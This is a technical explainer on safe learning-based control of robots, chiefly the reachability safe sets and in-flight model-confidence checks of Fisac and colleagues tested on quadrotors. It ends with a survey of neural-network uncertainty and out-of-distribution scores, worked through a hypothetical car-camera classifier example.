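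A learner that doesn't account for the supervisor may keep steering into the boundary, making control switch back and forth between the two. Akametalu and colleagues therefore added a term to the learner's cost function that grows without limit as V approaches zero. In a simulation of a cart swinging a pole upright on a short track, the learner with this term finished the task sooner and needed fewer overrides.

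The main practical obstacle is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The quadrotor model above has only two, so a grid with 50 points per variable has 2,500 points. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) use a quadrotor model with ten variables, which would need about 10¹⁷ points at the same resolution. At their estimate of a millisecond per point, the calculation would take about three million years. They split the model into three parts, with four, four and two variables, that can be solved separately without loss of accuracy. Updating the safe set for a new disturbance bound then took 3.1 hours. They cut this to about two minutes by starting from the previous safety function and solving the problem on a coarse grid before refining it. The split works only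 for models with a suitable structure, and the demonstrations were in simulation.

### How unfamiliar states shrink the safe set

The detectors described earlier compare an uncertainty score with a threshold and raise an alarm, whereas the disturbance bound varies with the uncertainty σ(x) and involves no threshold. Far from the data, σ(x) is larger, so the bound is wider and the calculation has to allow for a stronger worst-case disturbance. The robot then needs more room to stop, which leaves fewer states in the safe set.

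Suppose a quadrotor is falling at 2 m/s, and full thrust would slow it at 5 m/s² if there were no disturbance. If the disturbance bound is ±b, the supervisor can rely on a deceleration of only 5 − b. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 2/(5 − b) metres. The table gives the results for three predicted standard deviations, with a predicted mean of zero.

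| Predicted standard deviation | Disturbance bound | Deceleration in the worst case | Distance needed to stop from 2 m/s | Fastest safe descent at an altitude of 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 m/s² | ±0.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 0.44 m | 2.1 m/s |
| 0.77 m/s² | ±1.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 0.57 m | 1.9 m/s |
| 1.53 m/s² | ±3 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 1.0 m | 1.4 m/s |

If the quadrotor is 0.8 m above the floor, the learner may keep control under the two narrower bounds, but under the widest one the supervisor would already have taken over. The distance grows faster than the bound, and at ±4.5 m/s² it would be 4 m, more than the height of the room. Beyond ±5 m/s², full thrust might not hold the quadrotor in the air, and if the bound were that wide everywhere, the safe set would be empty.

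The table assumes the same bound at every altitude. In practice, the safety of a state depends on the bound at all the states the robot might pass through on its way to a stop. Suppose the quadrotor has plenty of data above 0.5 m, where the bound is ±0.5, and none below, where it is ±3. If it is falling at 2 m/s, it can lose some of its speed above 0.5 m and the rest below. The supervisor then has to intervene at 0.72 m, compared with 0.44 m if the bound were ±0.5 everywhere. The lack of data near the floor therefore restricts the robot even at altitudes where it has flown many times. This is an advantage over an alarm based on the current state, which would not go off until the quadrotor had dropped below 0.5 m.

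But the safe set is only as reliable as the standard deviations used to compute it, and these can't exceed the signal standard deviation that the robot has estimated from its data. If the quadrotor has so far met only weak disturbances, it might estimate a signal standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². The half-width of the bound is then at most 0.39 m/s², even at states far from all the data, and the calculated stopping distance is at most 0.43 m (again with a mean of zero). The bound still widens with distance from the data, but it may widen far too little.

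### Why the bound need hold only on one level set

Methods of this kind usually assume that the disturbance stays inside its bound at every state, or at least at every state in the constraint set. Fisac and colleagues prove that the true disturbance only has to stay inside its bound on one level set of the safety function, which is the set of all states where V equals some value α, with α zero or more. The safe policy can then keep the robot among the states where V is at least α. An early form of this result is in the 2014 paper.

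Once the calculation of V has converged, every safe state has some command that keeps V from falling, whatever value the disturbance takes within its bound. Otherwise, another update would lower V there. A robot that starts where V is at least α can therefore stay in that region. To leave, it would have to cross the level set where V equals α. It can wait until it reaches that level set to apply the safe policy, so only disturbances there could let it out.

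In the quadrotor example with a bound of ±1.5 m/s², and ignoring the ceiling, the safety function for a descent is the altitude minus the stopping distance. The level set for α = 0.3 m includes a quadrotor hovering at 0.3 m and one falling at 2 m/s at an altitude of 0.87 m. None of its states is lower than 0.3 m. Suppose a strong downdraught below 0.3 m pulls the quadrotor down at 6 m/s², which is far outside the bound and more than full thrust can overcome. If the supervisor intervenes only when V reaches zero, the learner is free to hover at 0.2 m, where the downdraught will make the quadrotor crash. If it intervenes at V = 0.3 m, the quadrotor never enters the downdraught and stays safe, even though the model is badly wrong near the floor.

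The theorem doesn't determine which level set the robot should use, or whether a suitable one exists. Always intervening at a high value of V would be safer, but would remove much of the freedom that learning was supposed to give the robot. Fisac and colleagues therefore keep the boundary at zero as long as measurements agree with the model, and intervene earlier when they don't.

### 95% at each state is not 95% over a level set

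The theorem requires the bound to hold at all states on a level set at once, but the 95% applies to one state at a time. If a level set had 25 points with independent disturbances, the probability that the bound holds at all of them would be $0.95^{25}$, or 28%.

The disturbances at neighbouring states are strongly correlated because the kernel assumes that the function is smooth. If they were perfectly correlated, the probability for the whole level set would be 95%. The true probability lies between this and the value for independent points, and depends on how long the level set is compared with the kernel's length scales. For 25 independent points to reach 95% together, each would need a probability of 99.8%, which raises z from 1.96 to 3.08. The bound would then widen from ±1.5 m/s² to about ±2.4 m/s², and the stopping distance from 2 m/s would increase from 0.57 m to 0.76 m. Oh and colleagues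 found a similar penalty when they moved from single points to a whole grid.

Fisac and colleagues want to know the probability that the bound holds throughout at least one level set between V = 0 and the robot's current value of V. A level set contains infinitely many states, so they approximate it by a finite sample of points. But the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points efficiently, which is very few if those points have to cover several level sets. They suggest evaluating each level set separately, with about 25 points each, and using the highest probability found. In principle this gives a lower limit on the desired probability, because the bound needs to hold throughout only one level set. With so few points, however, the result could still be too high, because the bound might fail between them.

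The robot can stay safe even when the bound fails, so a 28% chance that the bound holds everywhere on a level set would not mean a 72% chance of a crash. The game is solved for a disturbance that takes its worst value at every moment, which a real disturbance rarely does. Some violations even help, such as an unexpectedly strong updraught that slows a falling quadrotor. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the bound holds at a given state with probability q, the safe policy keeps V from falling there with probability at least q. So checking single states overstates the method's safety, while assuming the worst disturbance understates it, and nobody has shown that these two errors cancel. The 95% is best read as a setting for the robot's caution, not as the probability that a flight will end without a crash.

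Later methods seek guarantees for whole trajectories. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) constructs confidence intervals for the robot's predicted path without assuming that the model's errors at different steps are independent. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) simulates a finite number of possible versions of the dynamics to build a set meant to contain the entire true trajectory with a probability the user chooses. This requires a known limit on the unknown function's norm, which is hard to determine from data.

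## How Fisac et al. check the model in flight, and what the quadrotor tests showed

A disturbance bound is estimated from past data, and the robot may already be relying on it when it turns out to be wrong. Recomputing the bound and the safe set takes seconds or minutes, but a quadrotor that switches off its rotors at 1.5 m hits the floor in about half a second. Fisac and colleagues therefore have the robot compare its measurements with the bound throughout the flight. If the bound no longer looks credible, the safe policy takes over, even if the robot is still well inside the safe set.

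### Global and local safety confidence

According to the level-set theorem, the robot can stay safe if the bound holds throughout a single level set of the safety function, anywhere between V = 0 and the robot's current value of V. The global safety confidence γ(x) is the probability of this, given all measurements so far:

$$\gamma(x) = P\big(\exists\,\alpha \in [0, V(x)]:\; d(x') \in \hat{\mathcal D}(x') \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } V(x') = \alpha \;\big|\; \text{data}\big)$$

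The safe policy takes over once γ(x) falls to a threshold γ₀ that the designer chooses. At that point, the theorem applies with probability γ₀, and if it does, the robot stays within its constraints for all time. The robot may stay within them even if the theorem doesn't apply, so γ₀ is a lower bound on the probability of lasting safety, provided that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly.

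In the earlier example of a strong downdraught below 0.3 m, a quadrotor hovering at 0.4 m still has a level set beneath it, at V = 0.3 m, on which the bound holds, but a quadrotor at 0.2 m has none. If the measurements had given some evidence of the downdraught, γ would be high at 0.4 m and low at 0.2 m, and the safe policy would take over at a height between the two.

Every sample point on a level set adds a dimension to the integral that gives γ, so numerical methods can handle only about 25 points. Even the simplified version that treats one level set at a time may be too slow for a small robot's on-board computer.

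The local safety confidence λ(x) avoids the problem by considering only the state the robot is in now. It is the current probability that the true disturbance at that state lies inside the disturbance bound. If the bound runs from $d_-$ to $d_+$, and all the data so far give the disturbance a mean m and a standard deviation s, then

$$\lambda(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_+ - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_- - m}{s}\right)$$

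where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For a disturbance with several components, λ is the product of one such term for each. The learner keeps control while V is above zero and λ is above a threshold λ₀. Otherwise the robot carries out the safe policy, and the learner gets control back if both conditions hold again.

This guarantee is much weaker than the global one. If λ is 0.7, the safe policy keeps V from falling now with probability at least 0.7, but the guarantee doesn't cover the states the robot will reach next. Fisac et al. prove that a bound that holds with some margin at one state keeps holding for a short time. Suppose the true disturbance is 0.5 m/s² inside the edge of the bound, the disturbance and the edge together change by at most 2 m/s² per unit of distance in the state space, and the state moves at most 5 units per second. The bound then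 holds for at least 0.5/(2 × 5) = 0.05 seconds.

Fisac and colleagues call the local check a "useful heuristic effort". If the bound holds on a whole level set, the global guarantee also holds, although the local check does not verify this.

### A worked example

Suppose the Gaussian process predicts a disturbance of zero at some state, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The 95% bound then runs from −0.98 to 0.98, and λ is 0.95. The robot now measures a disturbance of 1.25 m/s² there, with a noise standard deviation of 0.375. By the formulas for the posterior, this reading gets a weight of 0.64, so the mean moves from 0 to 0.8. The mean is still inside the bound, but close to the edge:

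$$\lambda = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.98 - 0.8}{0.5}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.98 - 0.8}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(0.36) - \Phi(-3.56) = 0.64$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the safe policy takes over. It would have done so once the mean passed 0.72.

This calculation keeps the old standard deviation of 0.5. Fisac and colleagues did the same in their flights, to simplify the programming. Strictly, the new reading also reduces the standard deviation, in this case to 0.3. The table compares the two versions.

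| Mean after the new data | λ with the old standard deviation (0.5) | λ with the updated one (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

When the mean is inside the bound, the shortcut errs on the side of caution. Its larger standard deviation puts more probability beyond both edges, which makes λ too low. At a mean of 0.8, the safe policy takes over although the exact calculation would have left the learner in control. When the mean is outside the bound, the shortcut makes λ too high. But more than half of the probability then lies beyond the nearer edge whatever the standard deviation, so λ is below 0.5 in both calculations, and the safe policy takes over in both if the threshold is at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the shortcut would leave the learner in control at a mean of 1.2, when the exact calculation would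 not.

The designer chooses p and the threshold λ₀. A p close to 1 widens the bound and shrinks the safe set, possibly to nothing. A lower p restricts the learner less, but later measurements are more likely to contradict the bound. If λ₀ is close to p, the safe policy takes over after small mismatches between the measurements and the model, whereas a low λ₀ means the robot continues for longer with a model that may be wrong.

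### A test of the model, not of the input

Right after each update of the bound, λ equals p at every state, even far from all the data, because the bound there is widened just enough to contain 95% of the wider distribution. So λ can't serve as an OOD detector, but it can detect that the model is wrong once there is a measurement. The robot is more cautious in unfamiliar states because the larger standard deviation σ(x) widens the bound and shrinks the safe set.

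The same prediction error also reduces λ less where the model's predictive uncertainty was higher. In the example, a reading of 1.25 m/s² reduced λ to 0.64. At a state where the predicted standard deviation is 1.53 m/s² and the bound is ±3 m/s², the same reading moves the mean to 1.18 m/s² and reduces λ only to 0.88. The smaller drop is reasonable because the safety calculation already allows for disturbances of that size.

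The safe policy responds more slowly to a change in the disturbance at a state the robot has visited many times, because the Gaussian process treats old and new readings as measurements of one fixed function and averages them. Suppose the robot has 100 old readings at a state, averaging zero, and the disturbance there jumps to 1 m/s². With the same noise as before and a threshold of 0.7, the safe policy takes over after six new readings, or a fifth of a second at 30 readings per second. With 10,000 old readings, it takes over after 55. The delay grows only with the square root of the amount of old data because more data also make the bound narrower. Adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, as Fisac and colleagues suggest for slowly changing conditions, would shorten the delay.

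### The three flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework indoors, where cameras tracked the quadrotor's position and velocity. An on-board controller kept the vehicle level and stopped it drifting sideways, so the learner only had to control its height. The learner was a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts a controller's parameters step by step in the direction that seems to improve performance. Here the parameters set how strongly the thrust responded to errors in height and speed, with separate values for ascent and descent.

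The first flight tested only the safe set and the override. The disturbance bound was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, and the quadrotor neither updated nor checked it. The task was to switch between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The learner started in mid-air with all its parameters set to zero, so its first action was to let the quadrotor fall. At the boundary of the safe set, the safe policy commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor came to hover just above the floor.

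Control then switched back and forth near the boundary for a while. This slowed the learning, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands and the safe policy kept replacing those commands. After about 40 seconds, the learner got the quadrotor to climb towards its target, and by 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly following the reference. The safe policy then intervened only during the steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed, although the learner started with no prior knowledge of flying.

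In the second flight, the same quadrotor began with a hand-tuned controller and the same bound, but it updated the bound from its own measurements and checked it in flight. After 10 seconds it had enough data to fit a Gaussian process. The new safe set was ready about two seconds later, but it was too permissive. Several times, the measured disturbances came close to the edge of the new bound, λ fell below the threshold, and the safe policy made the quadrotor climb, which kept it away from the floor.

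The quadrotor then computed another bound from the first 20 seconds of data. The resulting safe set was larger than the original but smaller than the one after 10 seconds, and loss of confidence caused no further interventions. The updates later converged to a safe set that contained the whole trajectory, including the part the quadrotor had flown under the bad bound.

This flight is a real example of a problem described earlier, in which a Gaussian process fitted to little data predicts too little uncertainty. Its standard deviations couldn't have revealed the fault because they were themselves wrong, but the check found it by comparing the predictions with measurements. The check also lets the robot enlarge its safe set quickly and correct a mistake afterwards, instead of taking only steps that are certain to be conservative.

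The third flight used a lighter quadrotor, more sensitive to wind. The bound on the model's error was fixed at ±2 m/s², which amply covered the errors in still air. The quadrotor followed a slow wave up and down. At about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the floor. The on-board controller had to work harder to keep the quadrotor steady, which changed the vertical acceleration in a way the model did not include.

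When the researchers flew this test without the check, the quadrotor struck the floor repeatedly, and did so again the next time the reference took it down. With the check, the safe policy took over as soon as the measurements near the floor did not match the model, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The fan is an example of a changed mapping. The quadrotor was at altitudes and speeds it had already flown through, but the force at those states was new. The predicted variance depends only on where the measurements were taken, so it would have been just as low with the fan on as with it off, and only the prediction error could reveal the change. The quadrotor that crashed had both the safe set and the override, so those alone did not protect it.

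Fisac and colleagues show one flight for each condition, so the flights demonstrate the method but do not measure how often it fails. At the 95% confidence level, a single flight without a crash is compatible with any crash probability up to 95%, and showing that the probability is below 1% would take about 300 flights without a crash. The comparison with the fan is still good evidence of how the check works, because the two flights differed only in whether the robot used the check.

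### Smooth disturbances and a local guarantee

The local check compares the bound with what the robot is experiencing now, so it protects the robot only if the robot can detect signs of danger before reaching it. Fisac and colleagues assume that the disturbance changes at a limited rate from state to state, so a dangerous region is surrounded by a milder one. The fan fit this assumption well because its effect grew gradually towards the floor.

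A sharp edge would be much harder to handle. A quadrotor descending at 2 m/s that can slow down at 5 m/s² needs 0.4 m to stop, even without a disturbance. If it meets a downdraught stronger than its full thrust, and there was no sign of it in the air 0.4 m above, the check will raise the alarm too late. The assumption allows this, since any finite rate of change satisfies it.

Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, measured how dangerous it is to rely on present conditions. They simulated a drone flying between buildings, where the wind grows stronger towards street level. A method they call naive measures the wind at the drone's position and uses a safety function computed for wind of that strength everywhere. Their own method also measures how fast the wind is changing, and assumes it will keep getting worse at the highest rate recently measured. From this it calculates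 how long the drone has to return to a region where it can withstand the strongest wind, such as the open air above the roofs.

Tonkens and colleagues tested each method on 50 trajectories through random wind fields, with ten goals per trajectory. They computed some of the safety functions on a grid, as Fisac and colleagues did, and approximated others with a neural network.

| Method | Safety function | Trajectories with a safety violation | Average closest distance to the goals |
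|---|---|---|---|
| Present wind everywhere (naive) | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Present wind everywhere (naive) | Neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| Strongest possible wind everywhere | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Wind that keeps getting worse | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Wind that keeps getting worse | Neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

The check by Fisac and colleagues hands control to the safe policy when the measurements contradict the bound. The naive method works differently, but it shows that a correct description of the present state is of little use if conditions get worse during the flight. Assuming the strongest wind everywhere is safe, but with that assumption the drone often never left its starting region.

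The improvement depends on more prior knowledge. Tonkens and colleagues assume a known maximum wind strength, a known limit on how fast the wind changes from place to place, and a region to which the drone can retreat. In five trials with a real drone, their method had no crashes, compared with four in five for the naive one. But the researchers simulated the wind by adding disturbances to the position measurements, because the small drones were too sensitive to uneven gusts.

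Oh and colleagues instead use wider intervals, so that the bound holds everywhere at once rather than only locally. They also need no prior model of the robot's motion, because their Gaussian process learns the complete dynamics.

In one test, Fisac and colleagues set the joint probability to only 50%, and the true dynamics left the intervals somewhere on the grid. The computed safe set still contained no unsafe state. A joint guarantee can therefore be stricter than safety requires, which supports their view that a violated bound need not lead to a crash.

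In a second test, the true dynamics were random polynomials that didn't come from the assumed Gaussian process. The method certified 92% of the truly safe states with the squared-exponential kernel and 57% with a Matérn kernel. An older method that uses only a limit on the rate of change certified 11%, even though Oh and colleagues computed that limit from the true dynamics. All the sets from the Gaussian process were safe. But these were small, noise-free simulations, and the robot does not test the model while it moves, so the joint guarantee would lapse without warning if, for example, someone turned on a fan.

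*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* presents a controller that repeatedly plans ahead to keep whole trajectories safe, and proves that if the controller finds a safe plan at the start, it will keep finding them. The evidence for its performance so far comes from two numerical examples.

### Larger systems and errors in the safety function

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both Gaussian processes and reachability calculations scale badly with the number of variables. They reply that methods from other work can split some large systems into smaller ones, and that their contribution is the method of combining safety with learning.

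Some later work has made the updates faster. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) proved in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that a calculation can start from the previous safety function without ever declaring an unsafe state safe. In their examples, this was 1.6 times faster than starting afresh. The 2021 method of Herbert and colleagues, which builds on this result, took an average of 207 seconds to update the safe set of a simulated ten-variable quadrotor in flight, but less than a second for a two-variable model. The robot flies with an outdated bound until the update finishes, so a robot with many variables depends on something like the confidence check even more than one with few.

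Tonkens and colleagues consider grids unsuitable for computing the safety function with more than five or six state variables. A neural network can approximate the function without a grid, but training takes too long for the robot to recompute the function in flight for each new bound. They therefore train one network beforehand for a range of wind conditions and, in flight, select the function that fits the current conditions.

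As the table above shows, violations rose from 2% to 34% when a neural network replaced the grid. Many of them happened outside the windy areas. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of the difference to errors in the learned safety function. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) identifies one problem with methods based on reinforcement learning. These methods train the safety function, the controller and the adversarial disturbance at the same time, so each learns from two others that keep changing. In games between a controller and a disturbance, the best commands are usually extreme, such as full thrust or none, and the paper uses this to train the controller by ordinary supervised learning.

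Fisac and colleagues' check can't detect errors of this kind, because it compares the measured disturbance with the bound, and both may be correct while the safety function computed from them is wrong. In *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*, Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (2022) use a Gaussian process to model the error in the safety function itself. They tested this on a simulated chase between two vehicles. For one starting position, the value computed on the grid was 0.025, which means the pursued vehicle escapes. When they simulated the chase with the commands from the same calculation, the pursuer caught it, giving a value of −0.01.

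Vertovec and colleagues collected 1,000 such errors at random positions and fitted various regression models to them. Gaussian processes predicted the errors best, with a typical error of about 0.027, compared with 0.032 for the best decision tree and 0.043 for ordinary linear regression. A high standard deviation from the Gaussian process means that nobody has tested a similar situation. They propose using the standard deviation to decide which controller should be in charge, but they did not test the switching. They also admit there is no reason to expect these errors to follow a Gaussian distribution.

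### Measured states and learned dynamics

The framework requires measurements of the complete state, which a motion-capture system supplied in the experiments. Tonkens and colleagues also used one. Outdoors, a drone has to estimate its own speed, and any error in that estimate looks like a disturbance. The Gaussian process can average out independent errors, but a sensor that is always wrong in the same direction will make it learn a force that doesn't exist. Robots that rely on camera images don't have a short list of state variables to measure, so safety filters for them use learned world models instead.

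Another simplification is that the disturbance doesn't depend on the robot's commands. This is doubtful if the model is wrong about the effect of the commands, for example because a worn rotor produces less thrust than expected. The missing thrust is then largest when the safe policy commands the most thrust.

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, extended the analysis to disturbances that depend on the command, for models in which the command has a linear effect. They also replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks trained on the same task. The model is the average of their predictions, and the bound extends three standard deviations of those predictions to either side. The bound has one part for the motion without any command and another for the effect of the command.

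They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 108° of upright for 0.7 seconds, with 300 training samples. The safe set from the ensemble lay entirely inside the true one. When they ignored the disagreement between the networks and used only the average, the computed set included unsafe states. They also tried a bound with the same width at every state, set from the errors on held-out data. The largest errors determined that width and the safe set was empty, so the method was usable only because the uncertainty varied from state to state.

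Wang and colleagues then let a small wheeled robot with a payload drive inside a rectangle. The controller based on the average alone left the rectangle from both starting points, although both were safe according to its calculations. The controller based on the ensemble stayed inside from two nearby points. These are only a few trials, as with the quadrotor, and the model was not checked during the drive.

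The guarantee holds only if the true error lies inside the ensemble's bound at every state, and Wang and colleagues concede that the bounds may not reflect the actual errors. For a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, one can at least calculate how the uncertainty grows with distance from the data. There is no such formula for the ensemble's five neural networks, which could all be wrong in the same way.

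## How uncertainty scores are computed from neural networks

A Gaussian process gets its variance by averaging over all the functions that fit the data. In principle a neural network can do the same with its weights. If w stands for all the weights and D for the training data, the Bayesian prediction is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

The posterior p(w | D) gives the probability of each setting of the weights, given the training data. The corresponding integral has a closed formula for a Gaussian process but not for a neural network, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, nonlinear way. Computing the integral by brute force is also infeasible. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million weights, and trying only two values for each would take $2^{25{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations.

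Variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo both approximate the full posterior. Variational inference usually gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples of the weights whose distribution approaches the true posterior, but it is very slow. Gillis and Trappenberg report that when researchers used long Monte Carlo runs as a reference, approximations that need less computation often differed from it substantially. Most methods in use approximate only part of the posterior or don't use it at all.

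We can compare these scores using a hypothetical car whose camera network sorts images into pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The network receives images of a clearly visible pedestrian, a blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and a kangaroo, which appeared in no training image. A good OOD detector should flag only the kangaroo image.

### Confidence of a single network

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number $z_k$ per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

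$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a classifier's highest softmax probability as a baseline for OOD detection. The uncertainty score is one minus that probability. The entropy of the whole predicted distribution is a common alternative. Both scores require only normal training and one pass through the network.

Both scores assume that the network spreads its probability over several classes for unfamiliar inputs. Training doesn't directly encourage this, because it only optimizes the network to distinguish the known classes. Suppose the network predicts (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) for the clear pedestrian, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the blurred figure, and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the kangaroo, which stands upright like a pedestrian. Scoring each by one minus its largest probability gives 0.04, 0.50 and 0.20, so any threshold that flags the kangaroo also flags the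 blurred figure.

### Disagreement between networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. Engineers train M copies of the same network from different random starting weights, with the training images in a different order each time. At test time, every copy processes the image. The usual score is the mutual information from the entropy decomposition, which is also the average divergence of the individual predictions from their mean:

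$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\,\log_2\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

Suppose three networks all predict the probabilities given above for the clear pedestrian and the blurred figure. For the kangaroo, they predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the same as the prediction for the blurred figure, so the entropy of the average is 1.36 bits for both images. The mutual information, however, is 0 for the blurred figure and 0.31 bits for the kangaroo.

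This approach assumes that training makes the networks agree on familiar images but lets them differ on all others. If all three networks relied on upright posture, they would agree on the kangaroo too.

The main drawback of ensembles is the computation they require. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library of the same name and uses it to compare 23 methods. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a single network took about 3 hours to train, and the ensemble-based methods took about 25. The ensembles have ten members, so each image also needs ten forward passes.

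One way to reduce the computation an ensemble needs is to share all the layers except the last and train only ten last layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, this gave an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. This is probably because a last layer has essentially one best solution for a given set of features, so all ten converge to nearly the same weights. If so, the useful disagreement in a full ensemble comes from the earlier layers.

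### Many predictions from one trained network

Dropout is a training technique that sets each unit's output to zero with some probability at each training step. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. With dropout on, the network gives a slightly different prediction on each pass, and the score is the mutual information computed from these predictions, as for an ensemble.

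A clear photograph of a pedestrian activates many features that all indicate "pedestrian", so dropping half of them at random hardly changes the prediction. A photograph of a kangaroo may activate a few features for "pedestrian" and a few for "cyclist", so the prediction depends on which ones are dropped. Dropout requires training only one network, but in the *probly* benchmark Hofman and colleagues used 100 dropout passes per image, ten times as many as their ensemble used.

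The Laplace approximation is cheaper still, because engineers can add it to a finished network. In its most practical form, it treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and fits a Gaussian around their trained values. The width of the Gaussian comes from the curvature of the training loss. If the loss hardly changes when a weight changes, the data say little about that weight and its variance is large. Let φ(x) be the features that enter the last layer, and $S_k$ the covariance of the weights for class k. The variance of the logit is then

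$$\mathrm{Var}(z_k) = \varphi(x)^\top S_k\, \varphi(x)$$

Suppose there are two features, and the second was almost never active in training, so the weight variances are 0.01 and 1. A familiar image with features (2, 0) has a logit variance of 0.04. If the kangaroo has features (2, 2), its logit variance is 4.04. If the predicted probability of a pedestrian is 0.8 for both images, shifting the logit down or up by one standard deviation changes it to 0.77 or 0.83 for the familiar image, and to 0.35 or 0.97 for the kangaroo. Drawing logits from this distribution gives a set of predictions that can again be scored by mutual information.

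This works only if the kangaroo activates unusual features. If the earlier layers map it to the same features as a pedestrian, the variance will be just as low. A related method, the variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL), learns the Gaussian during training instead of fitting it afterwards.

### Evidence for each class

Evidential networks try to learn their own uncertainty, so that one pass is enough. Instead of class probabilities, they output the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. In the best-known version, from 2018, each $\alpha_k$ equals 1 plus a non-negative number that acts as the amount of evidence for class k. The prediction and the score, called vacuity, are

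$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

If the blurred figure gets α = (50, 40, 10), the prediction is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the vacuity is 0.03. The evidence is plentiful but split mainly between two classes. If the kangaroo gets α = (5, 4, 1), the prediction is the same but the vacuity is 0.30. With no evidence, every α is 1 and the vacuity is 1.

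The network has to output little evidence for images unlike those it was trained on, but standard training includes no examples of such images. Posterior networks estimate the density $p(\varphi(x) \mid k)$ of each class's training images in feature space and set $\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(\varphi(x) \mid k)$, where $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$. An image whose features are far from those of every class therefore gets almost no evidence.

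### Distance in feature space

Other methods measure directly how far an image's features are from those of the training data. For this to work, the network must not map unfamiliar images onto familiar ones. Researchers therefore constrain it so that, for any two inputs,

$$c_1\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x') \rVert \;\le\; c_2\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left inequality stops different inputs from collapsing to the same features, and the right one stops small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features. Networks approximately satisfy both inequalities if they have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and if training limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

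Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) trains one such network and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. With $\pi_k$ as the share of class k in the data, the score is

$$s(x) = -\ln \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal N\big(\varphi(x);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k\big)$$

Suppose the classes are equally common, with unit variance and centres at (0, 0) for pedestrians, (2, 0) for cyclists and (1, 3) for cars. The clear pedestrian at (0, 0) scores 2.8, and the blurred figure at (1, 0), halfway between pedestrians and cyclists, scores 2.7. A kangaroo at (1, −5) is also equally far from pedestrians and cyclists, but it scores 15.2. DUQ, a similar method, uses the distance to the nearest class centre, so it would give the blurred figure a somewhat higher score than the clear pedestrian.

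The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that has a squared-exponential kernel. As in an ordinary Gaussian process, the variance grows with distance from the data, but here the distance is between features. Each of these methods needs only one network and one pass, but relies on the features representing whatever makes the new image different.

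### Sets of distributions

Credal methods output a set of class distributions and treat the size of the set as the epistemic uncertainty. The simplest way to build this set is from an ensemble. For each class, the credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probabilities that any member predicts, and the set contains every distribution within these limits.

For the kangaroo, the limits are 0.1 to 0.8 for "pedestrian", 0.1 to 0.8 for "cyclist" and exactly 0.1 for "car". One score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. The highest is 1.37 bits, at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the lowest is 0.92 bits, at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so the score is 0.45 bits. The networks agree on the blurred figure, so the set contains a single distribution and the score is 0.

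Another score, the generalised Hartley measure, is based on how much probability the set leaves unassigned between classes. Each class is certain to get at least 0.1, which leaves 0.7 that may go to either "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The measure weights each such amount by the logarithm of the number of classes that share it:

$$GH = \sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 |A|$$

Here m(A) is the probability that must go to the group of classes A without being divided further. For the kangaroo, this gives 0.7 × log₂ 2 = 0.7 bits.

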